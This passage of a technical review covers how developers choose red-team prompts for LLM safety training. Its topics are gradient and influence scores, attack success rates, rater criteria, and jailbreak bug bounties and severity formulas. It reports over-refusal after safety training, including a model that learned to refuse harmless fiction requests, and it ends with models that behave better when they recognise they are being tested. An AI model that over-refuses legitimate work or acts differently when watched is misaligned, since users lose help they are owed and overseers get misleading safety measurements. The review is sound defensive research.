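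This suggests that the source of the attacks affects how well the training transfers. The experiment does not isolate the effect of variety, because prompts from the two sources may also differ in difficulty and style. It also used a single base model and automated judges.

More varied training data does not always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained classifiers to detect unsafe behaviour and found that adding more kinds of safety data improved detection of some unfamiliar failures but barely changed or worsened detection of others. Detecting failures is a different task from avoiding them, so this is only indirect evidence about training the target model.

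The *CHASE* results also show that measured over-refusal depends heavily on the test used. The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions but complied with only 44% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. It complied with just 8% of the XSTest prompts about games and fiction, apparently because many of the attacks had used fictional settings and it had learned to refuse requests with those settings. Its score on the conversation benchmark that Diao and colleagues used fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

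A developer who measured over-refusal on the ordinary instructions would count the whole safety improvement as a net gain. With XSTest and λ = 1, the over-refusal penalty would probably outweigh the 0.21 improvement in the StrongREJECT score, unless the original model already refused more than a third of the XSTest prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional requests may be acceptable if it blocks a very common type of attack. Whether it is acceptable depends on the model's users, and the developer has to make that judgment when choosing λ.

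Neither *AutoRed* nor *CHASE* varied the number of prompts while keeping their source the same. *CHASE* repeated its cycle of attack and defence, and the average reduction reached 76% after three rounds, with smaller gains each time. But each round used new attacks against an improved model, so this shows the effect of more rounds, not just more prompts. A developer can measure the effect of quantity by training on random samples of, say, 250, 500 and 1,000 prompts from one pool. If the last doubling adds almost nothing, more prompts of the same kind have almost no training value, however often they break the original model.

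The design that Kaushik and colleagues used would also suit red-team prompts. A developer would train a separate model on each of three sets of equal size: plain harmful requests, a random sample of attacks on those requests, and only the attacks that succeeded. The developer would then test each model on unfamiliar attacks and on harmless requests that look harmful. If utility varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the developer would need about seven runs per set, or 21 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two sets.

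## Predicting training value without retraining

Comparing three training sets can take 21 training runs, so no developer can retrain a model for every prompt in a large pool. Estimates that take less compute need only the current model. They predict a prompt's training value from the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters, from how often the model fails on it, or from a simple rule about the model's responses.

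### Gradient similarity

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a *loss*. For a prompt paired with a refusal, the loss is low if the model finds the refusal probable. The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased. One training step on an example z moves the parameters θ against its gradient, with a step size of η:

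θ_new = θ − η∇L(z)

Now take a target example t, such as a held-out attack with the refusal that the developer wants. If the step is small, the change in the target's loss is roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

L(t, θ_new) − L(t, θ) ≈ −η × ∇L(t) · ∇L(z)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive, and training on z lowers the loss on t. The sum is zero if they are at right angles, and training on z then leaves the loss on t unchanged.

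The table shows three prompts for an imaginary model with two parameters. The target's gradient is (2, 1) and the step size is 0.01.

| Prompt | Gradient | Dot product with the target's gradient | Predicted change in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 2) | 4 | −0.04 |
| Q | (2, 0) | 4 | −0.04 |
| R | (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.01 |

Many methods instead use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, so that an example does not rank highly just because its gradient is large. A developer who also wants to limit over-refusal can add a second target set of harmless requests with helpful answers, and penalise prompts that would raise the loss on that set.

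### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how the finished model would differ if an example had counted slightly more in training. At the end of training, the average gradient over all the examples is zero. Extra weight ε on example z adds ε∇L(z) to that average, and the parameters shift by some amount Δ until the total is zero again. Let H be the *Hessian*, the matrix that describes how the average gradient changes as the parameters change. Then

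HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

and the loss on the target changes by about

−ε × ∇L(t) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Removing z from a training set of N examples corresponds to ε = −1/N. Without H, the formula reduces to the dot product above.

The Hessian can change the ranking. Suppose the loss in the example curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so the first entry of each product counts only a quarter as much. The products are then 2.5 for P, 1 for Q and 0.5 for R. P and Q no longer tie, and R now helps instead of harming.

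The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why the estimates can still fail: the approximation of the inverse Hessian is inaccurate, fine-tuning may not have reached the point where the average gradient is zero, and a change in the parameters need not change the model's behaviour. For example, a developer wants the model to refuse, but the score describes only the probability of one particular refusal.

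Both estimates also ignore redundancy. They predict the effect of a set by adding up the effects of its members, so two near-duplicates each count in full.

### The present model's success rate

In reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge gives each a reward of 1 if it is safe or 0 if it is a failure. A common method called GRPO then gives every response an *advantage*:

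advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the responses are safe, or all are failures, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

This suggests scoring a prompt by p(1 − p), where p is the attack's success rate. The product is the variance of the reward, and it peaks when p is one half. To see why it should matter for learning, suppose p depends on a single adjustable number s through the curve p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The slope is p(1 − p), so the same small change in s moves a success rate of 50% about 13 times as far as one of 2%. Fisher information contains the same product, but there it measures how much we can infer about a model from a result, not how much the model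 can learn.

*ThinkPrior* (2026) uses a related score, the chance that a group of G responses contains both outcomes:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The table applies both scores to the example pool and to two other success rates, with groups of eight.

| Prompt | Success rate | p(1 − p) | Chance of both outcomes in eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 57% |
| A2, A3 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 83% |
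| B1 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 94% |
| B2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 83% |
| C1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Even chance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 99% |
| Rare failure | 0.02 | 0.02 | 15% |

B1 comes first in the pool, and A1, the strongest attack, ranks above only C1.

More general arguments also support p(1 − p), under some conditions. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that the improvement from one small training step is at most proportional to the variance of the reward. The paper adds that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes this dependence. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) states that the distance between the current model and the best one training could reach is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. This bound is an approximation that holds only when β is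 large. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it gives 12.5, while the exact formula in the same paper gives 4.3.

The experiments behind these scores used maths questions. Foster and colleagues trained on the questions with the highest p(1 − p) and matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. Final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. Each step took more computation, because the model first had to attempt extra questions for the program to choose among. *LearnAlign* (2025) combines p(1 − p) with gradient similarity, also for reasoning tasks.

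### Why rare failures score too low

The score p(1 − p) does not reflect severity. Suppose one prompt makes the model insult the user half the time, and another elicits usable instructions for a weapon 2% of the time. If the developer considers the second failure 100 times as bad and counts an insult as one unit of harm, the expected harm per attempt is 0.5 for the first prompt and 2 for the second. The score still ranks the first prompt higher, at 0.25 compared with about 0.02.

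Multiplying the penalty for a failure by c multiplies the variance by c². With c = 100, the second prompt would score 196 and easily rank first. GRPO cancels this correction when it divides by the standard deviation, so a developer would have to give severe failures more weight another way, such as by repeating those prompts.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a prompt makes the model fail 2% of the time, eight attempts will produce no failures 85% of the time, and a program that estimates the failure rate from those attempts would drop the prompt as solved.

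When a rare failure turns up, GRPO gives it a large weight. One failure among eight responses gets an advantage of −2.47 and each of the seven safe responses gets +0.35, whereas in an even split the advantages are ±0.94. The squared advantages add up to 7 in both cases. The hard part is finding the failure, so a team could spend extra attempts on prompts where a failure would be severe. *Beyond Variance* (2026) seeks out rare outcomes in maths by pairing a hard problem that the model sometimes solves with an easy one that it sometimes gets wrong. With this selection method, the model solved 22.2% of the problems in a competition set within eight attempts, compared with 16.8% with selection by variance.

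None of this applies directly to supervised training, where the developer supplies the refusal. Supervised training on C1 can still change the model, because the model may assign the supplied refusal a probability below 1 even if it has never failed on the prompt.

### Filters on the present model's behaviour

A simpler approach is to keep a disguised prompt only if the model answers it but refuses the same request in plain form. This shows that the model already treats the request as forbidden but fails to refuse it when it is disguised. The developer can then train the model to respond to the disguised prompt with the refusal it gave to the plain one.

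Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used this filter at Google DeepMind. They disguised harmful requests from HarmBench with role-play, extra text and long lists of harmless requests, and the filter left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own refusals cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a separate set of harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that look harmful.

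This result concerns red-team prompts directly, but it does not show how much the filter contributed, because the experiment compared ways of training on the filtered data. Filtering may not always help. The filter would have removed every role-play prompt from the pool that Zhou and colleagues used, yet those prompts produced the second-best defence in that study. Kaushik and colleagues found that keeping only successful adversarial questions made models worse on other question sets.

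### Testing an estimate by retraining

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well an estimate predicts the results of real training runs:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the result, such as its loss on the target examples.
3. Predict each result by adding up the estimated values of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the measured results.

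For the three attack families from the previous section, adding up the add-one values predicts a utility of 0.58 for A and B, 0.40 for A and C, and 0.38 for B and C. The last two predictions are right, but the measured utility of A and B was only 0.34. The sum ignores overlap between families and ranks the worst pair first, so the rank correlation between predicted and measured utility is −0.5. A gradient score also ignores overlap, so it could fail in the same way.

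*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test takes hundreds of training runs, so a team would have to run it on a small model and hope that the result carries over to larger ones. Random variation between runs also limits the score. If this variation is as large as the real differences between subsets, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured results.

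A removal test takes fewer runs. The team deletes the examples with the highest estimated values, retrains, and compares the result with that of deleting the same number at random. An addition test adds such examples instead of deleting them. The random comparison is essential because deleting any tenth of the data can change a model.

### Finding unsafe training data

Several studies have tested whether gradient methods can find the training examples that make a model unsafe, so that those examples can be deleted. They pair a harmful request with a harmful answer. Red-team training pairs the same kind of request with a refusal, so the studies are only indirect evidence about which red-team prompts to keep.

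Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples from AdvBench mixed with ordinary ones. For each harmful answer from the resulting model, they checked whether the highest-scoring training example was a harmful one. With 20 ordinary examples in the mix, the gradient dot product was right 95% of the time. With 230, it was right 0.1% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which needs no gradients, was right about 98% of the time in both mixes. In the larger mix, however, this method's top 20 examples included only about half of the harmful ones, and 16% for a second model.

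Pan, Shi and colleagues had more success with cosine similarity in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025). They mixed 97 unsafe pairs from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, into more than 41,000 other examples. Using whole harmful responses as targets worked poorly, because most of the words in a long response are harmless and obscure the signal. So they had a classifier find some likely unsafe training examples, checked them by hand and used the confirmed ones as targets.

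They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. With Llama 3 8B, gradient similarity scored 0.52 and the best safety classifier, WildGuard, scored 0.45. On a second collection, WildGuard scored higher, at 0.86 to 0.74. The researchers then deleted the top 100 examples and retrained. Their method gave the lowest attack success rate for both models on both collections. However, the tests had only 30 and 20 prompts, and it beat the best alternative by one to four prompts.

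Another experiment gives stronger evidence for gradients. The researchers hid 150 gender-biased examples among 10,000 short biographies. Most safety classifiers do not cover gender bias. Gradient similarity scored 0.47 and 0.53 with two models, while a general embedding model scored 0.09.

### DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues compared gradient methods with simpler ones on three tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing a model's factual claims to the training examples that support them. The simpler methods included random selection, word matching, similarity of internal representations, and safety classifiers.

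The researchers selected fine-tuning examples for one of three general tests and trained Llama 3 8B on them. LESS, a gradient method designed to choose fine-tuning data, scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2 on the three tests. Random selection averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6 with a fraction of the computation. A weighted version of representation similarity scored 62.4, 59.6 and 66.9. In the pre-training experiments, every method slightly beat random selection, but a classifier that rates how educational a text is roughly matched or beat the best gradient-based method.

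The second task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary ones. In a harder version, some of the ordinary examples were refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the same detection measure as above. The first three methods used Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Ordinary examples only | With refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
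| Gradient similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The similarity methods misclassified many refusals as unsafe examples, apparently because their styles are similar. This matters for red-teaming, where a training set may consist largely of harmful requests paired with refusals.

Gradient methods did best at tracing facts once the researchers altered names in the training data so that matching words was no longer enough to find the answer. No method did best on all three tasks.

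### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

Two studies from 2026 retrained models on ordinary fine-tuning data after changing the examples with the highest scores. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, deleting the top 10% of examples worked no better than deleting 10% at random, regardless of the method used to choose them. The clear exception was refusal, where the best methods were a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and a language model that read the examples.

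They also mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which made the model misbehave more widely. Deleting half the data at random reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 18.7% to 13.9%. Using influence functions to choose what to delete reduced it to 12.2%, using the classifier reduced it to 2.7%, and using the language model reduced it to zero. When the harmful trait is visible in the text, reading the text can work much better than computing gradients.

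Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then deleted those examples, counted them twice, or replaced their responses. Their main experiments concerned questions with no reliable answer, but they repeated the procedure for safety refusals with OLMo2 7B. The table shows three changes that should have made the model refuse harmful requests more often. Higher scores are better on both tests.

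| Change | Harmful jailbreak prompts: chosen by influence | Harmful jailbreak prompts: random choice | XSTest: chosen by influence | XSTest: random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the most helpful examples twice | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.536 | 0.524 |
| Delete the most harmful examples | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.516 | 0.600 |
| Replace the responses of the most helpful examples with refusals | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.252 | 0.504 |

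The unchanged model scored 0.792 and 0.516. Influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of counting examples twice or deleting them, but neither change improved on this baseline for harmful prompts. Rewriting the chosen examples made the model much safer than rewriting random ones did, so the ranking contained useful information. But the XSTest score halved, which suggests that the model learned to refuse too broadly.

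Pairing red-team prompts with new refusals is closer to rewriting training examples than to reweighting them, so influence scores might help a developer choose which prompts to pair. Luo and colleagues did not test this on a pool of attacks.

A much smaller study did find a benefit from deleting examples. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) took one real training step on each of 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests, and measured how each step changed the model's internal features linked to refusal. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected the wrong features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

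### When an estimate is worth its cost

Measuring success rates takes almost no extra compute in reinforcement learning, because the model already writes several responses to each prompt. A team can use these rates to skip prompts from which the model currently learns nothing, as long as it retests those prompts later and reserves places for severe failures. The filter on plain and disguised requests takes similarly little extra compute if the team has already judged the responses.

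Gradient scores are harder to justify. In the fine-tuning experiment by Jiao and colleagues, gradient scoring took an estimated 11 times as much computation as random selection, enough to train on about eleven random sets and keep the best. It makes most sense when a team has access to the model's weights, has clear examples of the behaviour it wants to change, and needs to find a few relevant examples in a large mixed collection that neither a classifier nor a language model can pick out. It is less useful in a pool where nearly every prompt is an attack, because most of the prompts are already relevant.

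Random selection is a sensible default if the prompts are similar or already evenly spread across attack families. If one family dominates, the team should draw equal numbers from each family. Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts has 900 from family A, 80 from B and 20 from C. A random draw of 60 prompts contains none from C about 29% of the time, while a balanced draw takes 20 from each.

None of the tests of gradient scores above included a balanced draw from a pool of red-team prompts. A team that wants to use such a score could compare the top-scoring prompts with a random set and a balanced set of the same size, training on each several times. If it can't run that comparison, the balanced draw is the safer choice, because it needs only the family labels and avoids selecting only one kind of attack.

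## Asking people and models to rate prompts

A balanced draw treats all the prompts in a family as equally good. To choose within a family without running every prompt, a team can ask people or a language model to rate the prompts. Raters can work from the prompt's text alone or from a *finding*, which is a prompt together with the response it produced and the tester's notes. They rate how useful the prompt or finding is, whereas a judge only decides whether a response is a failure.

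### What raters assess

Five criteria come up often. Most of them need more information than the prompt itself contains.

| Criterion | Question for the rater | What the rater needs besides the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm could follow if the attack worked? | The response, and knowledge of what attackers can already get elsewhere |
| Novelty | How different is this from known attacks? | A catalogue of known attacks |
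| Realism | Could a real user or attacker have sent this? | Examples of real use and real attacks |
| Clarity | Is it plain what the prompt asks for, and what would count as a failure? | The scoring rule |
| Relevance | Does the prompt test the risk on its label? | A written definition of that risk |

Rating severity from the prompt alone measures the harm the attacker asked for, which may be much greater than the harm they obtained, because a model can respond to a request for a weapon with instructions that don't work.

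### From ratings to a ranking

The simplest way to combine ratings is to add them. Multiplying them instead can change the order of two findings rated from 1 to 5.

| Finding | Severity | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, a very severe failure that the team has seen before | 5 | 1 | **6** | 5 |
| Y, a moderate failure with a slightly new technique | 3 | 2 | 5 | **6** |

Adding the two scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on the other, whereas multiplying them gives a lower result the more unequal they are, for the same sum. One more point of novelty would add 1 to X's sum but double its product.

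The ranking by product also depends on where the scale starts. If raters use 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, X's product becomes 4 × 0 = 0 and Y's becomes 2 × 1 = 2. A dull finding rated 2 on both criteria ranks below X on the old scale, with a product of 4 to X's 5, but above X on the new one, with 1 to X's 0. The order by sum stays the same.

Whether to add or multiply the points depends on what a point means. If each extra point means three times as much harm or novelty, adding the points already multiplies the underlying amounts, because 3ᵃ × 3ᵇ = 3ᵃ⁺ᵇ. Multiplying the points makes sense only if a 4 means twice as much as a 2, and few rubrics define their points that carefully.

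A *gate* is a minimum score that a finding must reach regardless of its other scores. A gate of 2 for novelty excludes X. Gates suit requirements that nothing else can make up for, such as being able to reproduce the failure. They also save work if the team checks the easiest one first.

Raters can also compare findings in pairs and say which is more valuable. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns these choices into scores s, using the same kind of curve as item response theory:

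P(raters prefer i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If raters prefer X to Y three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and X's score is higher than Y's by ln 3, or about 1.1. If they also prefer Y to a third finding three times out of four, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, that they will prefer X to the third.

Comparisons remove one source of disagreement, because a strict rater and a lenient one may give different numbers and still agree on which finding is better. But they don't show whether even the best finding is worth keeping. They also take a lot of work, since a pool of 1,000 prompts has 499,500 pairs. An efficient sorting procedure needs only about 9,000 comparisons, but it assumes that raters never contradict themselves.

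### OpenAI's challenge for gpt-oss-20b

In August 2025 OpenAI invited the public to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) reports that the challenge had a $500,000 prize pool and emphasized vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the criteria included the severity and breadth of the harm and the novelty and reproducibility of the finding. A panel of experts from several laboratories, including OpenAI, scored the entries.

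These criteria produce different rankings. In the example pool, A1 does best on reproducibility. If the team already knew about failure mode 1, B1 or B2 would do best on novelty, though they work much less often. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much weight each criterion gets, and a panel that scores by overall impression may weight the criteria differently from one entry to the next.

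The challenge attracted over 5,900 participants, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a research centre whose member placed in the top 20. Holistic AI (2025), a company on one of the ten winning teams, reports more than 600 submissions and an award of $50,000. Ten awards of that size would use up the whole prize pool, so tenth place may have received $50,000 more than eleventh, even if their scores were close.

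The successful entries in these announcements focused on methods. Holistic AI and University College London built a tool that maps the steps of an AI agent's work, and used it to find weaknesses that appear only when a model acts as an agent. The entry that MCML describes studied weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model's reasoning. Every entrant also had to submit a write-up of their strategy and how they made the discovery. A high rank is therefore little help in deciding which of an entry's prompts belong in a test set.

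### Bounties with gates

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Most bounties for AI safety depend on gates more than on sums.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty in March 2026 for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws. One category covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, and these attacks must work at least 50% of the time. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show plausible and material harm. General jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

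A 50% gate would pass A1, A2 and A3 and reject B1, B2 and C1, so the team would keep three prompts from the example pool for failure mode 1 and none for the other two modes. Some prompts would also pass or fail by luck. In ten attempts, a prompt with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of working at least five times, and one with a true rate of exactly 50% has about a 38% chance of falling short. A reproducibility gate suits a bounty, where someone has to confirm each report, but in a test set it removes the intermittent failures that are hardest to find again.

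OpenAI's bug bounty also requires that the problem be fixable. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying the goal is "to reward for bug fixes". SecurityWeek gives the maximum as $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear steps for fixing them. This requirement makes sense for a developer who wants repairs, but a severe failure that nobody knows how to fix may be the most important one to keep in a test set.

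OpenAI runs separate, invitation-only bounties for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first *universal* jailbreak, a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for the first to clear five questions without triggering moderation. Requiring more questions makes a bounty much harder to win. If a prompt has an 80% chance of success on each question, independently of the others, it clears five questions 33% of the time and ten only 11% of the time.

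Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays up to $35,000 for each jailbreak that gets past its safeguards against biological threats. Only novel, universal jailbreaks qualify, and an internal rubric sets the amount by how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. An earlier round offered up to $15,000. In a test of a prototype of these safeguards, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail.

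A public challenge on the bounty platform HackerOne shows how rarely people pass a test like this. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, two used several separate jailbreaks, and one used a jailbreak that the organisers called "borderline-universal". That last case required judgment, even though whether a jailbreak is universal sounds like a simple yes-or-no question.

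When bounty programmes receive duplicate reports, they usually reward only the first. Anthropic's programme for ordinary security flaws does this, and requires each report to include enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Paying nothing for an exact duplicate matches its marginal value, since it adds nothing. OpenAI's bounties for biological jailbreaks go further and give the main prize only to the first universal jailbreak, even though a second might use a different technique and expose a different weakness. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty offers a payment for each novel universal jailbreak.

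The size of a payment is a poor measure of a prompt's value. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the maximum for exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's main bug bounty is 23 times the $7,500 in its safety bounty. The gap may reflect the cost of attracting skilled people to each kind of work as much as the harm they prevent. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticises developers for grading submissions themselves with rubrics that outsiders can't see, and calls for them to publish their severity rubrics.

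### Two published severity scores

The bounty operator 0din.ai has published its formula. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* scores a jailbreak technique from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of the tested vendors, models and subjects on which the technique works. Fidelity is the average quality of the harmful answers, from 0 to 1. The table contains the operator's own example and two invented techniques.

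| Technique | Vendors | Models | Subjects | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's example | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 0.8 | 6.95 |
| Works everywhere, but the answers are useless | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Perfect answers from one model on one subject | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 0, by rule | 1.0 | 3.65 |

So a technique that produces only useless answers could outscore the operator's example if a model counts as affected whenever it stops refusing. 0din.ai avoids this by accepting a response for a bounty only if it scores at least 70% on a standard test for dangerous substances, or 80% on a test for copying a copyrighted novel. The technique must also work on at least one model outside three families that 0din.ai considers too easy to break.

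The perfect answers from one model get the lowest score of the three. That may be reasonable for ranking techniques by how widely attackers could use them, but the developer of the affected model would disagree. The formula also has no term for novelty and weights every subject equally, so a technique gains as much from the copyrighted novel as from a nerve agent.

Anthropic has published an early draft of a different scale, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Raters score four things:

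- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0. Reviewers can raise the level but can't lower it, so the procedure doesn't correct ratings that are too high.

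Capability gain can change while the prompt and the response stay the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated level 0. A team that stores severity ratings with its prompts should therefore also store the date and the tools the raters used for comparison.

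A team can't simply reuse a severity score to choose test prompts, partly because of how it scores discoverability. A technique that is already public gets the full discoverability score because anyone can use it, and one that a trusted tester keeps confidential gets 0. A bounty for novel jailbreaks instead rewards techniques that aren't yet known. Anthropic may also raise the severity level of a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, while OpenAI's safety bounty requires that a fix be possible.

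### How far people agree

Raters can disagree because they define harm differently. In interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, two practitioners were unsure whether a model that supplies the lyrics of a pop song has done anything wrong. One of them had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels did not fit his understanding of copyright. Another practitioner could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he did his research.

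Practitioners also disagreed about evidence. Some were unsure whether a prompt counts as adversarial if it works on one model but not another, or in one attempt but not the next. Some responses began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. One practitioner pointed out that many jailbreaks look worse than they are, because the instructions they produce are wrong or fictional.

All 22 practitioners had trained in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming. This shared background may hide some of the disagreement. One of them said that only professionals could assess whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Raters without that knowledge might agree on a wrong rating.

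A study of a related task measured how often people disagree, which the interviews don't. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) asked language models to criticise software diagrams, then had people with relevant training label each criticism valid, invalid or uncertain. Two people reviewed each of the 428 criticisms, and they chose the same label 65% of the time.

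That figure sounds better than it is, because people who chose labels at random would also agree fairly often. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement statistic, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32. Together with the observed disagreement of 35%, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 49% of the criticisms. Another reviewer had to settle the disagreements before the researchers could use the labels.

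Agreement on the severity or novelty of red-team prompts could be higher than this, because software diagrams have no single correct form and criticism of them is a matter of opinion. It could also be lower, because rating severity requires guessing what an attacker would do next. A team should measure agreement on its own prompts, separately for each criterion, by having at least two people rate some of the same prompts before dividing up the rest.

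### Models as raters

Language models can rate a whole pool of prompts cheaply. *BELLS-O*, for example, instructs a model to screen prompts for clarity, realism and distinctiveness. A practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that security researchers often have a language model check whether a jailbreak prompt is relevant, readable and coherent. These checks can discard broken prompts, but an attack that hides its request in garbled text might work even though it would fail the readability check.

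Some systems automate the rating of whole findings. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that assigns one of five severity levels based on how completely the target complied, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the category of the attacker's goal. The method always gives the same inputs the same label, which people would not. But two responses in the same category with equal compliance get the same severity, even if one contains a working method and the other a made-up one.

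*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also computes novelty, as the distance between a new attack and known starting prompts and public benchmarks. Comparing against an explicit list instead of a rater's memory lets anyone check the result. But an attack that circulates privately will look new because it isn't on the list, and an old technique in unfamiliar words may look new too. Experts audit a sample of the findings to estimate how many are false alarms, and the system retests each failure to see whether it recurs.

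Delcourt and colleagues give an idea of how reliable a model's unchecked criticism is. On ten unaltered diagrams, people confirmed 64% of the problems reported by GPT-5.3-Codex, 36% of those from GPT-5 mini and 32% of those from a small Gemma model. The instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Across all three models, people confirmed 49% of the reported problems when the models had more detailed guidance and 27% when they had the shorter version.

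If a model were equally unreliable as a critic of red-team prompts, a team that deleted every prompt the model faulted would lose many good ones. The team could instead use the model's reports to decide which prompts a person should read. Asking several models would help less if they share blind spots, as safety judges often do.

### Why realism matters

If a model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in use. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the prompts that it takes for real ones but only 2% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the prompts in a test set, the measured failure rate is

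0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

A second model with the same two failure rates might recognise only 10% of the prompts. Its measured rate would be 9.2%, so the first model would look almost twice as safe, although users would see both fail equally often. Unrealistic items therefore lower the measured failure rate and can rank models in the wrong order.

The jury in the gpt-oss-20b challenge took an interest in this problem. The entrant ndurner, who received an honourable mention, had documented that the model behaved inconsistently depending on whether it seemed to be under evaluation.

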